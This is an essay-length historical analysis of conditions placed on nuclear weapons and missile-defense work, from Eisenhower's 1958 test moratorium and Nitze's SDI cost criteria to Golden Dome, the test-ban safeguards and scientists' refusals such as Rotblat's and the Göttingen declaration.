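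The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a permanent ban. He also offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks on October 31, if the Soviet Union did not test either. The advisers of 1949 had no description of the evidence that would show whether the other side was complying. The experts had now given Eisenhower one, and Soviet scientists had accepted it too.

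The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower announced that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension. Governments usually use their discretion in these cases to go ahead with the weapon, but Eisenhower used his to maintain a halt that the condition allowed him to end.

The technical agreement was less stable than it had looked. Data from American underground tests that autumn suggested the experts had been too optimistic about distinguishing small explosions from earthquakes. American theorists also worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The Soviets suspected that the Americans were using new science to escape a settled conclusion. Some probably were, but the detection problem was real, and the control posts that might have reduced it did not exist.

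At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Khrushchev had not made clear whether a French test would count, which left him to decide.

In July 1961, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that testing would resume that fall. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note during the meeting. According to his memoirs, Sakharov argued that new tests would endanger the negotiations and world peace, and would mainly help the United States, which could use them to improve its weapons. He reversed the usual argument about rivals by treating the Americans' greater gain from renewed testing as a reason for Soviet restraint.

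Khrushchev answered Sakharov at dinner, in front of the other guests. He said that the Americans had carried out more tests, and asked whether Sakharov could prove that the Soviets had learned more from fewer. He added that scientists should leave foreign policy to the politicians, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Khrushchev understood the objection well enough to argue with it, but Sakharov had no leverage beyond his advice, and he kept working on the devices for the new series.

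The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, and the United States followed two weeks later. A better network for detecting secret explosions would have made no difference, because Khrushchev had announced his tests beforehand. The experts' advice on how to discover cheating could not give a leader who wanted to test openly a reason to refrain.

Their work did influence the next agreement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easiest, and left underground testing legal. When the United States later supported a complete ban, President Clinton's 1995 safeguards still allowed for withdrawal if officials lost confidence in the stockpile.

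### Can any condition survive a race?

McMahon gave the argument for racing in its plainest form in November 1949. If the Soviet Union got the Super first, he wrote to Truman, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". If this is right, no scientist's condition on American work can hold, because the government would have to break it as soon as it doubted the rival. The argument needs five premises:

- the rival can build the weapon;
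- it will build it whatever we do;
- we could not find out in time that it was breaking a promise;
- if it succeeds first, we will suffer a harm that we cannot repair by catching up;
- building the weapon ourselves will prevent that harm.

The Soviet Union proved able to build a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 it tested a device that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb with a yield of a few megatons.

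The Soviet Union would probably have tried to build a fusion weapon whatever the United States did. Soviet physicists had presented a study of such a weapon to a government council on December 17, 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee*. Sakharov, who joined the work in 1948, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and would have continued either way. His testimony is valuable because he knew the program and had become a critic of the arms race.

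Even if the Soviets would have built a hydrogen bomb regardless, American decisions may have affected how soon they did. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that the committee running the Soviet program discussed its hydrogen bomb project within four days of Truman's announcement, and the government adopted a resolution on the project on February 26. The timing suggests a response to Truman, though some of this might have happened anyway after the successful Soviet atomic test of 1949.

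A ban on testing would have been fairly easy to enforce, because a large test was likely to be detected. The commissioners told Truman that they expected to detect the first Soviet explosion of this type, and Fermi and Rabi also relied on this. A ban on research would have been almost impossible to enforce, since the United States had no reliable way to see calculations or design work inside a closed Soviet laboratory.

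The fourth premise is the most doubtful. York worked out what might have happened if the United States had followed its advisers, kept improving its atomic bombs and begun a hydrogen bomb program only after the Soviet test of August 1953. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their superbomb in November 1955, and the United States would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton atomic bomb it tested in 1952 and a much larger capacity to produce weapons. York concluded that the delay would not have upset the nuclear balance.

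York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, by which time the Americans would already have had a superbomb. He assumed that the Mike explosion had spurred the Soviets on and that its fallout might have given them clues. Soviet veterans have since said that they got nothing useful from the fallout, which weakens that part of his case. But the explosion could still have spurred them on, because they knew from it that a much bigger explosion was possible.

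York also had the advantage of hindsight. In January 1950 nobody had found a workable design, and the commissioners thought either country might need only about three years. Truman had to consider that the Soviets might succeed well before 1955, and he could not know that an American program begun in 1953 would catch up so quickly. York's history shows that waiting would probably have been safe, but not that Truman could have been confident of this.

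As for prevention, the United States got its superbomb three years before the Soviet Union did. The Joint Chiefs believed that the American weapon would deter a war, while most of the advisers thought that atomic bombs already did so. No such war took place, so later events don't settle which view was right. But the commissioners had noted a danger that McMahon's argument leaves out: the United States might be more vulnerable to such bombs than Russia, because ships could deliver them. If American work led the Soviet Union to get its weapon any sooner, it increased the threat it was supposed to meet.

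Another objection to the argument, from Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, is that well-meaning experts have sometimes helped start a race against an opponent who was not racing. Germany decided against a large atomic bomb program in 1942, while fear of a German bomb was driving the Manhattan Project. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

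Both are strong examples against assuming that a rival will build whatever it can. The hydrogen bomb is a poor example for Belfield's case, because the Soviet program was real, and he acknowledges that intelligence has also underestimated rivals. Some American officials had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. His evidence therefore supports finding out what a rival is doing before starting a sprint more than it supports assuming that the rival is idle. Scientists who want to work only if the race is real would need some right to see the intelligence, which the physicists of 1944 did not have.

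The race argument is thus much stronger against a promise to do no research than against a limit on testing. The promise would have required trust that neither government had. A limit on testing, like the one Bush's group proposed in 1952, would have let the United States continue its design work and respond when instruments detected a Soviet explosion. But someone would still have had to decide what counted as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953, for example, used fusion but was smaller than the largest American atomic bomb.

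## Conditions written into law and government policy

Truman never took up Fermi and Rabi's plan for the hydrogen bomb. Since the 1980s, however, American governments have adopted several technical conditions as policy, and Congress has written some of them into law. Scientists don't have to get such a condition to the President, as Szilard had to with his petition, because the President has already accepted it. But a government that adopts a condition usually keeps the power to decide whether it has met the condition and to drop it.

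### Paul Nitze's tests for missile defense

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for defenses that could stop Soviet missiles in flight, which led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI. The program complicated his other aim of negotiating deep cuts in nuclear weapons, because the Soviets argued that a shield would force them to build more missiles. In a note he dictated in February 1985, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called both aims "articles of faith with the President" and thought the government's usual committees could not reconcile them.

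In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan and to Secretary of State George Shultz, said the United States would deploy new defenses only if they could survive an attack and if adding to them cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lists effectiveness as a third test, but the directive and the law that followed used only the first two.

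Nitze was a former banker who had worked in government on and off for forty years. He took his technical arguments from others, consulting scientists at the national laboratories, some of whom he had known for decades. James Timbie, a State Department physicist, helped him draft the wider strategy. Nitze's position was closer to Stimson's over Kyoto than to Szilard's, because he attended the meetings where Reagan and his cabinet discussed arms control and could press his point there.

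Some of SDI's supporters saw Nitze's tests as sabotage. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, claimed that their purpose was "to kill—not to enhance—the prospects for SDI". General William Burns, who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, answered that they were "a formula for killing an early, imprudent deployment". Both men thought the tests could prevent at least an early deployment, though they disagreed about Nitze's motives.

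### How the cost test works

Nitze's phrase for the second test was "cost-effective at the margin". It compares what each side would pay for the next step in a competition:

R = (defender's cost of countering an addition to the attack) ÷ (attacker's cost of making that addition)

A defense passes if R is less than 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker can add a one-warhead missile for $60 million, and the defender needs three more interceptors at $15 million each to stop it. The defender pays $45 million, so R is 0.75 and the defense passes.

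Now suppose the attacker adds no missiles but puts five decoys on an existing one, at $1 million each. If the defender can't tell decoys from warheads, it needs 15 more interceptors, which cost $225 million. The attacker has spent $5 million, so R is 45 and the defense fails badly. A defense has to pass against the attacker's cheapest response, because that is the one the attacker will choose.

The test ignores the cost of the first version of the system. A shield could cost a trillion dollars and still pass if each later addition was cheap. The test also doesn't measure value for money. A rich country might gladly pay $45 million to stop a $5 million threat to one of its cities. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that cost should be weighed against a system's purpose and the value the country places on it, and notes that governments seem to apply this test only to missile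 defense. His objection is strong if the question is whether a defense is worth buying. But Nitze wanted to know whether a defense would encourage the Soviets to build more missiles, and the ratio is a sensible measure for that question.

The ratio is also hard to calculate for weapons that don't exist. Costlow points out that Nitze set his criteria while SDI was still exploring technologies. Estimates of the cost of Soviet countermeasures varied enormously, so the result depended heavily on who made the estimate. A Soviet source put an efficient set of countermeasures at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of the American shield. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quoted that figure as an extreme one and argued that the cost ratio was no longer "a sound reason for opposing SDI".

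### From a directive to a statute

Reagan adopted both tests on May 30, 1985, in the White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (NSDD-172). He wrote that the United States would not develop or deploy defenses "unless the research indicates that defenses meet strict criteria", and that it would judge them "desirable only if they are survivable and cost-effective at the margin". He argued that an enemy in a crisis might strike first at a defense that could not protect itself, and that a defense that was cheap to overwhelm would encourage an enemy to build more missiles.

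Reagan was mainly telling officials how to talk about SDI, though his words look like a firm conditional demand. He listed the criteria among twelve themes for them to stress, and required them to clear major statements with his national security adviser. He did not say who would decide whether a defense met the criteria. He also noted that some options offering "interim capabilities" might be available early, which people who wanted early deployment could use to argue for it.

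Congress strengthened the condition that November. Under a law summarized in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2001), the government could not deploy any part of an SDI system until the President formally certified to Congress that the system was survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Congress then had to authorize the money in a new law. The President still decided whether the system met these criteria, but he would have had to put his finding in writing and win a vote on it. In December 1987 Congress separately banned the deployment of any antiballistic missile system without specific authorization.

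The Pentagon was already pressing for an early start, and in February 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked Reagan to approve deployment in phases. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, he compares the first phase to "laying the foundation of the house" and asks Reagan to decide that he would like to deploy it "as soon as we can". He also wanted to plan the program around a looser reading of the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting U.S. and Soviet missile defenses. His three requests did not include a finding that the first phase passed Nitze's tests.

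Weinberger had allies outside the government. In March 1987, the Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990's* argued that the United States could start deploying the most mature systems in the early to mid-1990s and add the rest later. Planners expected the first phase to stop only part of a Soviet attack. A partial defense would mainly have helped American missiles survive, but Reagan had written in his directive that the goal "is not, and cannot be, simply to protect our retaliatory forces".

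### The physicists' study of 1987

That April the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, released a study of directed-energy weapons, lasers and particle beams meant to destroy missiles from a great distance. These weapons were the most ambitious part of SDI. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group, whose members had access to classified information.

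The group found that every candidate weapon fell far short of what missile defense required. Chemical lasers needed at least a hundred times more power with good beam quality, and excimer lasers needed at least ten thousand times more energy per pulse. The group also doubted that space-based equipment could survive an attack. It estimated that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and survivable.

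If they were right, nobody in 1987 could honestly have certified that a defense built on these weapons was survivable. Under the law, a President who didn't know whether a system would survive could not deploy it. If Congress had instead told him to deploy unless the system proved vulnerable, he could have gone ahead without knowing.

The officials who ran SDI called the group's conclusions too pessimistic. Their stronger objection was that the first phase would rely on interceptors that collide with missiles, which the group had not studied. The Society's governing council went further than the study group and opposed any early commitment to deploying SDI components. Because this was advice on policy, officials could reject it while accepting all the physics in the study.

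### How the condition disappeared

The United States complied with the 1985 law because it never deployed an SDI system, but the law was probably not the reason it didn't deploy one. No system was ready, Congress gave the program less money than Reagan asked for, and the ABM Treaty banned a nationwide defense. Weinberger's request shows that at least one powerful official would have gone ahead sooner, but he would have met these obstacles before anyone needed to test the certification requirement.

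A related case shows that a statute can bind the government. In 1984 Congress barred the Pentagon from testing a new antisatellite missile against an object in space unless the President certified four things, including that testing was necessary to avert "clear and irrevocable harm to the national security". Reagan certified them in August 1985, and in September an F-15 fighter destroyed a satellite with one of the missiles.

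Congress then set a different condition in laws of 1985, 1986 and 1987, which barred further tests against objects in space until the President certified that the Soviet Union had carried out such a test. Reagan could meet the earlier condition with his own opinion about national security, but this one required a Soviet test that other people could check. The Soviets didn't carry one out, and the Air Force gave up the program in 1988. The ban very probably constrained the administration, which had just shown that it was willing to test and stopped when the law changed.

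Nitze kept defending his criteria, and *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a later chapter of the biography, describes him repeating them as the next administration took office. But in 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward defending against small attacks, and the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the rival whose response Nitze had wanted to discourage. In February 1996 Congress repealed both the certification requirement and the 1987 ban in a list of repeals in the yearly defense act. President Bill Clinton had vetoed an earlier version of the act, partly because it required a national missile defense by 2003, but he signed the version that contained the repeals.

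A 1985 law had forbidden the deployment of a missile defense system until it met two conditions. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 instead made it American policy to deploy an effective defense against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible". The government was now supposed to deploy once the technology worked, even if an enemy could respond cheaply.

### Does any test govern Golden Dome?

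In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a new missile shield, later named Golden Dome. His executive order called for defenses against attacks by any adversary, including interceptors based in space. It did not require the defenses to be survivable or cost-effective against the offense, and the law that once required both had not been in force for 29 years.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), companies developing Golden Dome's space-based interceptors must pass four technical milestones to win prizes, and 12 contractors have passed the first. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Larger contracts for a full constellation would follow if General Michael Guetlein's directorate, which runs the program and wants to build the system, finds it feasible.

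Outsiders can't easily check the costs either. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system that could carry out the whole executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein had estimated his program's cost at $185 billion over 10 years and argued that independent estimators did not understand its design. But the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on the system.

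A headline from Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome* quotes Guetlein on affordability: "We Cannot Protect This Nation And Bankrupt It At The Same Time". That is a limit on what the United States can spend, which is a separate question from what Russia or China would have to spend in reply.

Space-based interceptors would probably fail Nitze's cost test. They circle the Earth, so most are out of range when a missile takes off. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an American Physical Society panel's estimate that the United States might need at least 1,600 interceptors to stop one modern solid-fuel missile. If a rival could add such a missile for a hypothetical $80 million, each interceptor would have to cost less than $50,000, including the launch into orbit, to pass the test. The United States could use some of the same interceptors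 against missiles fired from distant places or at different times, but a rival could prevent this by firing several at once from one area.

In September 2026 Guetlein announced a narrower goal, to defend first against an attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) calculate that even these limited attacks could involve a dozen or more missiles and tens of warheads, with sophisticated countermeasures. A supporter of the program could reasonably argue that Nitze's test matters less here because North Korea can't afford a long arms race, but Russia and China would also have to plan for a shield that might grow.

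The remaining outside check is Congress's control over funding. In August, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the program depends on Congress. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators cut a $17 billion request in a draft bill in November. The committee complained that the administration was relying on reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, and that this "threatens" the program's success. Its members objected to how the administration wanted to pay for the shield, and a different budget request could satisfy them.

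### Clinton's four criteria

Clinton signed the 1999 act, but it made deployment subject to yearly votes on funding, and he took this to mean that nobody had yet decided to deploy. He said he would decide in 2000 on four grounds: the threat from countries such as North Korea, the state of the technology, the cost, and the effect on American security more broadly, including arms control. He set no threshold for any of them and would judge all four himself.

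The proposed system would launch interceptors from Alaska to collide with warheads in space. In April 2000 the American Physical Society's council set a stricter condition, urging the government not to decide on deployment unless analysis and intercept tests showed that the system worked against the countermeasures an attacker could be expected to use. Decoys were the main worry, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space.

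The missile defense system failed two intercept attempts before it faced realistic decoys. An interceptor hit its target in October 1999, but another missed in January 2000 after a blocked cooling line disabled its heat sensors. On July 8, the part that was supposed to hit the target never separated from its booster rocket. The Pentagon had wanted two successful intercepts before it reviewed whether the system was ready, but it had only one.

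On September 1, Clinton announced in a speech at Georgetown University that he would not authorize deployment. He said he did not have enough confidence in the technology and in the effectiveness of the whole system, and he left the decision to his successor.

The failed tests clearly influenced Clinton, who probably would not have given the same speech after three hits. But he had other reasons to wait. Russia had refused to amend the ABM Treaty, which the system would have violated, and several allies were uneasy. The immediate decision was whether to start building a radar on an Alaskan island, and the rest of the system was so far behind schedule that he expected a short delay there to make little difference. With an election two months away, waiting also let him avoid committing the next president.

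Clinton's formal criteria probably didn't constrain him. They listed matters that any president would have considered, so he would very likely have deferred the system even if he hadn't published them. But publishing them helped him answer Congress, which had voted overwhelmingly for deployment as soon as the technology allowed. He could now reply that the technology wasn't ready and cite test results that everyone had seen.

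George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and did not adopt the criteria. He withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, which removed one of Clinton's reasons for waiting. On December 11, 2002, an interceptor failed to separate from its booster, as one had in July 2000. Six days later, Bush announced that the first interceptors would be in place in 2004.

Bush had a better test record to point to than Clinton, since five of eight intercept attempts had succeeded by then, including four in a row. Clinton had wanted the tests to show whether the system worked well enough to deploy, whereas Bush planned to deploy a basic version and improve it afterward. A law Congress passed in December 2001 required only a plan for successfully demonstrating each critical technology "before that technology enters into operational service". The missile defense program's director would write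 the plan himself, and the Pentagon's chief tester could only comment on it.

### The safeguards on the test ban

Clinton also attached conditions to a promise of restraint. On August 11, 1995, he announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, however small. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, had just concluded that the country could stay confident in its weapons without the very small tests that some officials wanted to keep.

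Clinton listed six safeguards. In the first five, he committed the United States to:

- fund "stockpile stewardship", which uses inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation to check weapons without exploding them;
- keep the weapons laboratories modern enough to attract good scientists;
- stay able to resume testing;
- improve the monitoring of other countries' tests;
- improve its intelligence on foreign nuclear programs.

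The sixth condition provided for withdrawal from the treaty. If the secretaries of defense and energy told the President that they could no longer certify high confidence in a type of weapon critical to deterrence, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw and test. The three laboratory directors, the Nuclear Weapons Council and the commander of the strategic nuclear forces would advise the secretaries.

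This exit depended on the state of America's own weapons, which its scientists could examine, whereas Eisenhower's 1958 moratorium had depended on Soviet conduct. The scientists still could not use the exit themselves, because the secretaries would make the finding and the President would decide how to respond.

The yearly assessments began as presidential policy, and Congress wrote them into law in 2002. Each director must state whether an underground nuclear test is needed to resolve a problem with the stockpile. The secretaries must send the directors' reports unchanged to the President, who passes them to Congress. The scientists of 1945 had no such protection when Compton and Nichols passed on their papers with their own comments.

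On October 7, 1999, as the Senate considered the treaty, laboratory directors Paul Robinson of Sandia, John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore testified before the Armed Services Committee. None of them would guarantee that stewardship could replace testing forever. Browne and Tarter thought stewardship had a good chance of succeeding with steady funding. Robinson was more critical, and warned that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it observed a strict ban while other countries carried out tests too small to detect.

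In a joint statement the same week, the three directors expressed confidence that a fully supported program could maintain the deterrent without testing. Their confidence therefore depended on money that future Congresses would have to provide. They added that if the program fell short, the sixth safeguard allowed the President to withdraw from the treaty. Supporters of the treaty could accurately quote the directors' confidence, while opponents could point out that the statement gave no guarantee.

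The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve it. The testimony probably didn't decide the result. Nearly all the Republicans voted against it, many were also worried about verification, and the party's leaders had scheduled the vote knowing that the treaty lacked support. But the directors' doubts gave undecided senators a respectable reason to vote no.

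The treaty has never entered into force, so the United States has nothing to withdraw from and the sixth safeguard has lost its original purpose. Stewardship continues, as do the yearly assessments, which have repeatedly found no technical need for a nuclear explosion.

On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosive test in 2020.

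Trump gave other countries' testing as his reason and did not claim that the American stockpile had a problem. The safeguards describe when a president should consider testing, but no law forbids him to test for another reason, even after the directors have reported that he doesn't need to. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to require a finding of technical need would change that, although a president could still try to use his emergency powers to test anyway.

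### What it takes to remove a condition

| Condition | Judge of the trigger | Who could remove it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitze's tests in Reagan's directive | The administration | Any president | Later presidents gave the program other goals |
| Nitze's tests in the 1985 law | The President, followed by a vote in Congress | Congress and the President, by passing a law | Congress repealed them in 1996 |
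| Ban on antisatellite tests | The President, after a Soviet test | Congress, by not renewing it | It held until the Air Force gave up the program |
| Clinton's four criteria | Clinton | Clinton or his successor | Bush did not adopt them |
| Test-ban safeguards | Two cabinet secretaries, then the President | Any president, except that Congress controls the money and the yearly assessment | The assessments and funding outlived the treaty's defeat |

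A president can abandon his own policy, or his predecessor's, without anyone's approval. He may lose support if the public remembers the promise, but few people outside the field would have noticed that Bush was no longer using Clinton's criteria. Repealing a statute takes majorities in both chambers and usually the President's signature, which is hard to get while Congress and the President disagree. But a party that wins control of Congress can put the repeal in a defense act that the President needs to sign anyway, as Congress did with Nitze's tests in 1996.

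The antisatellite ban was legally the most fragile of the five, since each version expired within about a year unless Congress passed another. It still held because a majority in Congress kept renewing it and the administration could not meet the condition for lifting the ban by reinterpreting that condition.

The test-ban safeguards lasted for a different reason. They pay for laboratories, supercomputers and thousands of jobs, so laboratory directors and members of Congress have an interest in defending them every year. By contrast, no one lost funding when Congress repealed Nitze's tests. The directors are less than ideal judges of the program, because they certify its success and their laboratories benefit from it. But they also have a reason to report problems, which can bring in more research money.

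## Conditions backed by refusing to work

The directors of the weapons laboratories have a say on nuclear testing because the law requires their assessment every year. Most scientists have no such role, but a government that wants a new weapon needs people to make it. Some scientists have therefore set conditions for working on weapons, which they can enforce by refusing to work, without having to persuade any official. Whether a refusal constrains the government depends on how much the government needs the people who refuse.

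### What gives a refusal force

Suppose a defense ministry employs 40 engineers on the guidance system of a new missile. If one leaves, the ministry can hire a replacement within weeks. If 30 leave together and few other people in the country know the work, the program might stop for two years. The ministry may give in to their conditions if a rival is about to deploy a similar missile, but it can wait if the missile has a low priority. If the engineers leave after finishing the system, the ministry has little reason to bargain, because it already has the design.

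A refusal is therefore strongest when the refusers are hard to replace, act together, cause a delay the government can't accept, and act before the work is finished. It is hard to have all these advantages at once. Delay harms a government most in wartime, when colleagues are least willing to join a refusal and officials are most likely to treat it as disloyalty.

An engineer who quits withdraws all her labor but loses her access to the people who make the decisions. If she refuses a single task, she keeps that access for as long as her employer tolerates the refusal. A scientist who withholds a result has already done the work, and her leverage lasts only until someone else finds it too.

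### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. But the remark is plausible, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge.

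Toward the end of 1944, Rotblat concluded that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He no longer had a reason to work on the bomb, so he asked for permission to return to Britain, but he did not ask anyone to stop the Allied project.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could refute the details, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

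Rotblat acted on his own condition by leaving the Manhattan Project, which went on without him. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The Army lost only one physicist, and it stopped his example from spreading by keeping his reasons secret.

Groves did not share the scientists' condition. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war on March 27, 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but would not remove the need to go ahead.

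Rotblat also asked why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave. The most common answer was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives, and they put off their objections until peacetime. Some feared for their careers. Byers reports that the physicist Richard Feynman said late in life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

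A larger group might have had some leverage at the end of 1944, because the laboratory had not yet finished designing the plutonium bomb. But most of the scientists did not know what Groves knew about the German program. Those who waited for the test gave up what leverage they had, because by then the Army had a working design.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

Eighteen West German physicists and chemists refused much earlier, when their country had no bomb program. They included Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, and the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Max Born. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. But Franz Josef Strauss, who became defense minister in 1956, wanted nuclear weapons for the new army, the Bundeswehr, and had privately given some of the physicists the impression that he wanted West Germany to have its own.

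In November 1956 several of them wrote to Strauss and the minister for atomic affairs. They refused to help make nuclear weapons and asked for a binding assurance that their fears were groundless. They said they would speak out publicly if the government planned to acquire or make such weapons. Strauss met them in January 1957, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He then told them the government did not want nuclear arms under national control either, but thought NATO's European members needed a large nuclear force.

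Some of the group were willing to take the matter no further. But on April 5 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery, and a week later the eighteen published a declaration. The University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives an English text. The signers said that a single tactical weapon had an effect like the Hiroshima bomb's. They advised a small country like West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons, and stated that none of them would help to produce, test or use such weapons. They said they would gladly keep working on peaceful nuclear energy, which the government was keen to develop.

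Adenauer, who faced an election in September, replied that the advice concerned foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with science. According to The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), he complained that the scientists should have come to him first, although some of them had written to his ministers five months earlier.

On April 17 he met with five of them, and the two sides issued a joint statement. The government confirmed that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists for help. The signers had wanted it to give up possession as well as production, so it had granted only the part of their demand that required no sacrifice.

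The government went on to equip the Bundeswehr for nuclear war. In May it accepted an American plan to supply NATO armies with launchers, and Adenauer won an absolute majority in September. Strauss went to Washington in April 1958 to order the first launchers. The warheads remained in American custody, as the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1958).

The eighteen would have been very hard to replace in a German bomb program because they led much of the country's nuclear research and taught the people who might have taken their places. But the Bundeswehr could use American warheads without help from German physicists, so their refusal did not give them leverage over Adenauer's policy.

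West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons three years before the physicists' declaration. Anniversary tributes often credit the physicists with preventing a German bomb, and Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, warns that such tributes can turn into myth. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, argues that West Germany never aimed at an independent arsenal. He credits the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union with ending the idea of a nuclear West Germany through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. If he is right, the declaration fails the second part of the test for binding, because the government would not have built a national bomb anyway.

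The one serious alternative was a joint project with France, which, according to Krieger, secretly offered around the start of 1957 to develop and produce warheads with West Germany. This would have been legal because the 1954 promise covered only weapons made on German soil. The eighteen could have made the project harder for the German side, but French scientists could have done much of the work. Charles de Gaulle ended the cooperation after he returned to power in 1958.

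The declaration had a clearer effect on public opinion. In an English summary of his book, *Protest of the physicists*, Lorenz concludes that it stimulated debate about nuclear weapons and gave later protest movements a point of reference. The declaration probably also made a national bomb program less attractive to any later chancellor, who would first have had to find physicists willing to work on it.

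### The pledge against missile-defense money

American academics tried refusing on a much larger scale in 1985. That spring, the office in charge of SDI, Reagan's missile-defense program, began recruiting university scientists. It soon had about 3,000 inquiries, which it presented as enthusiasm for the program. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with pledges to refuse SDI work. The Cornell petition, quoted by Physics Today, argued that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers".

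Signers promised not to seek or accept SDI money. They also called on Congress and the public to stop supporting the program, according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). They worried that well-known universities would give SDI a respectability it hadn't earned. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, thought Congress would see every application for funds as a scientific endorsement.

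By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics research departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that most of Princeton's physics and mathematics faculty had signed too.

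The pledge did less well among engineers, whom SDI needed more. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes how one of them, J.R. Shealy, used SDI money for his research on growing semiconductor crystals.

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the program's director, answered that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but he was right that its reach was limited. Most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, whose employees had little control over who paid for their work. For some of them, signing a pledge would have meant promising to resign.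 About a dozen prominent scientists therefore sponsored a separate letter for laboratory staff, asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

The Pentagon also had some leverage. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told senators that he was not keen to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, "even for basic research". SDI and the wider Pentagon paid for a growing share of physics research as the signatures accumulated.

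Many physicists also disagreed with the pledge's method. In a poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society, commissioned by the Union of Concerned Scientists, 62 percent opposed deploying SDI systems and 23 percent favored it. But 77 percent supported basic laboratory research on SDI, the kind of work the signers were refusing to do.

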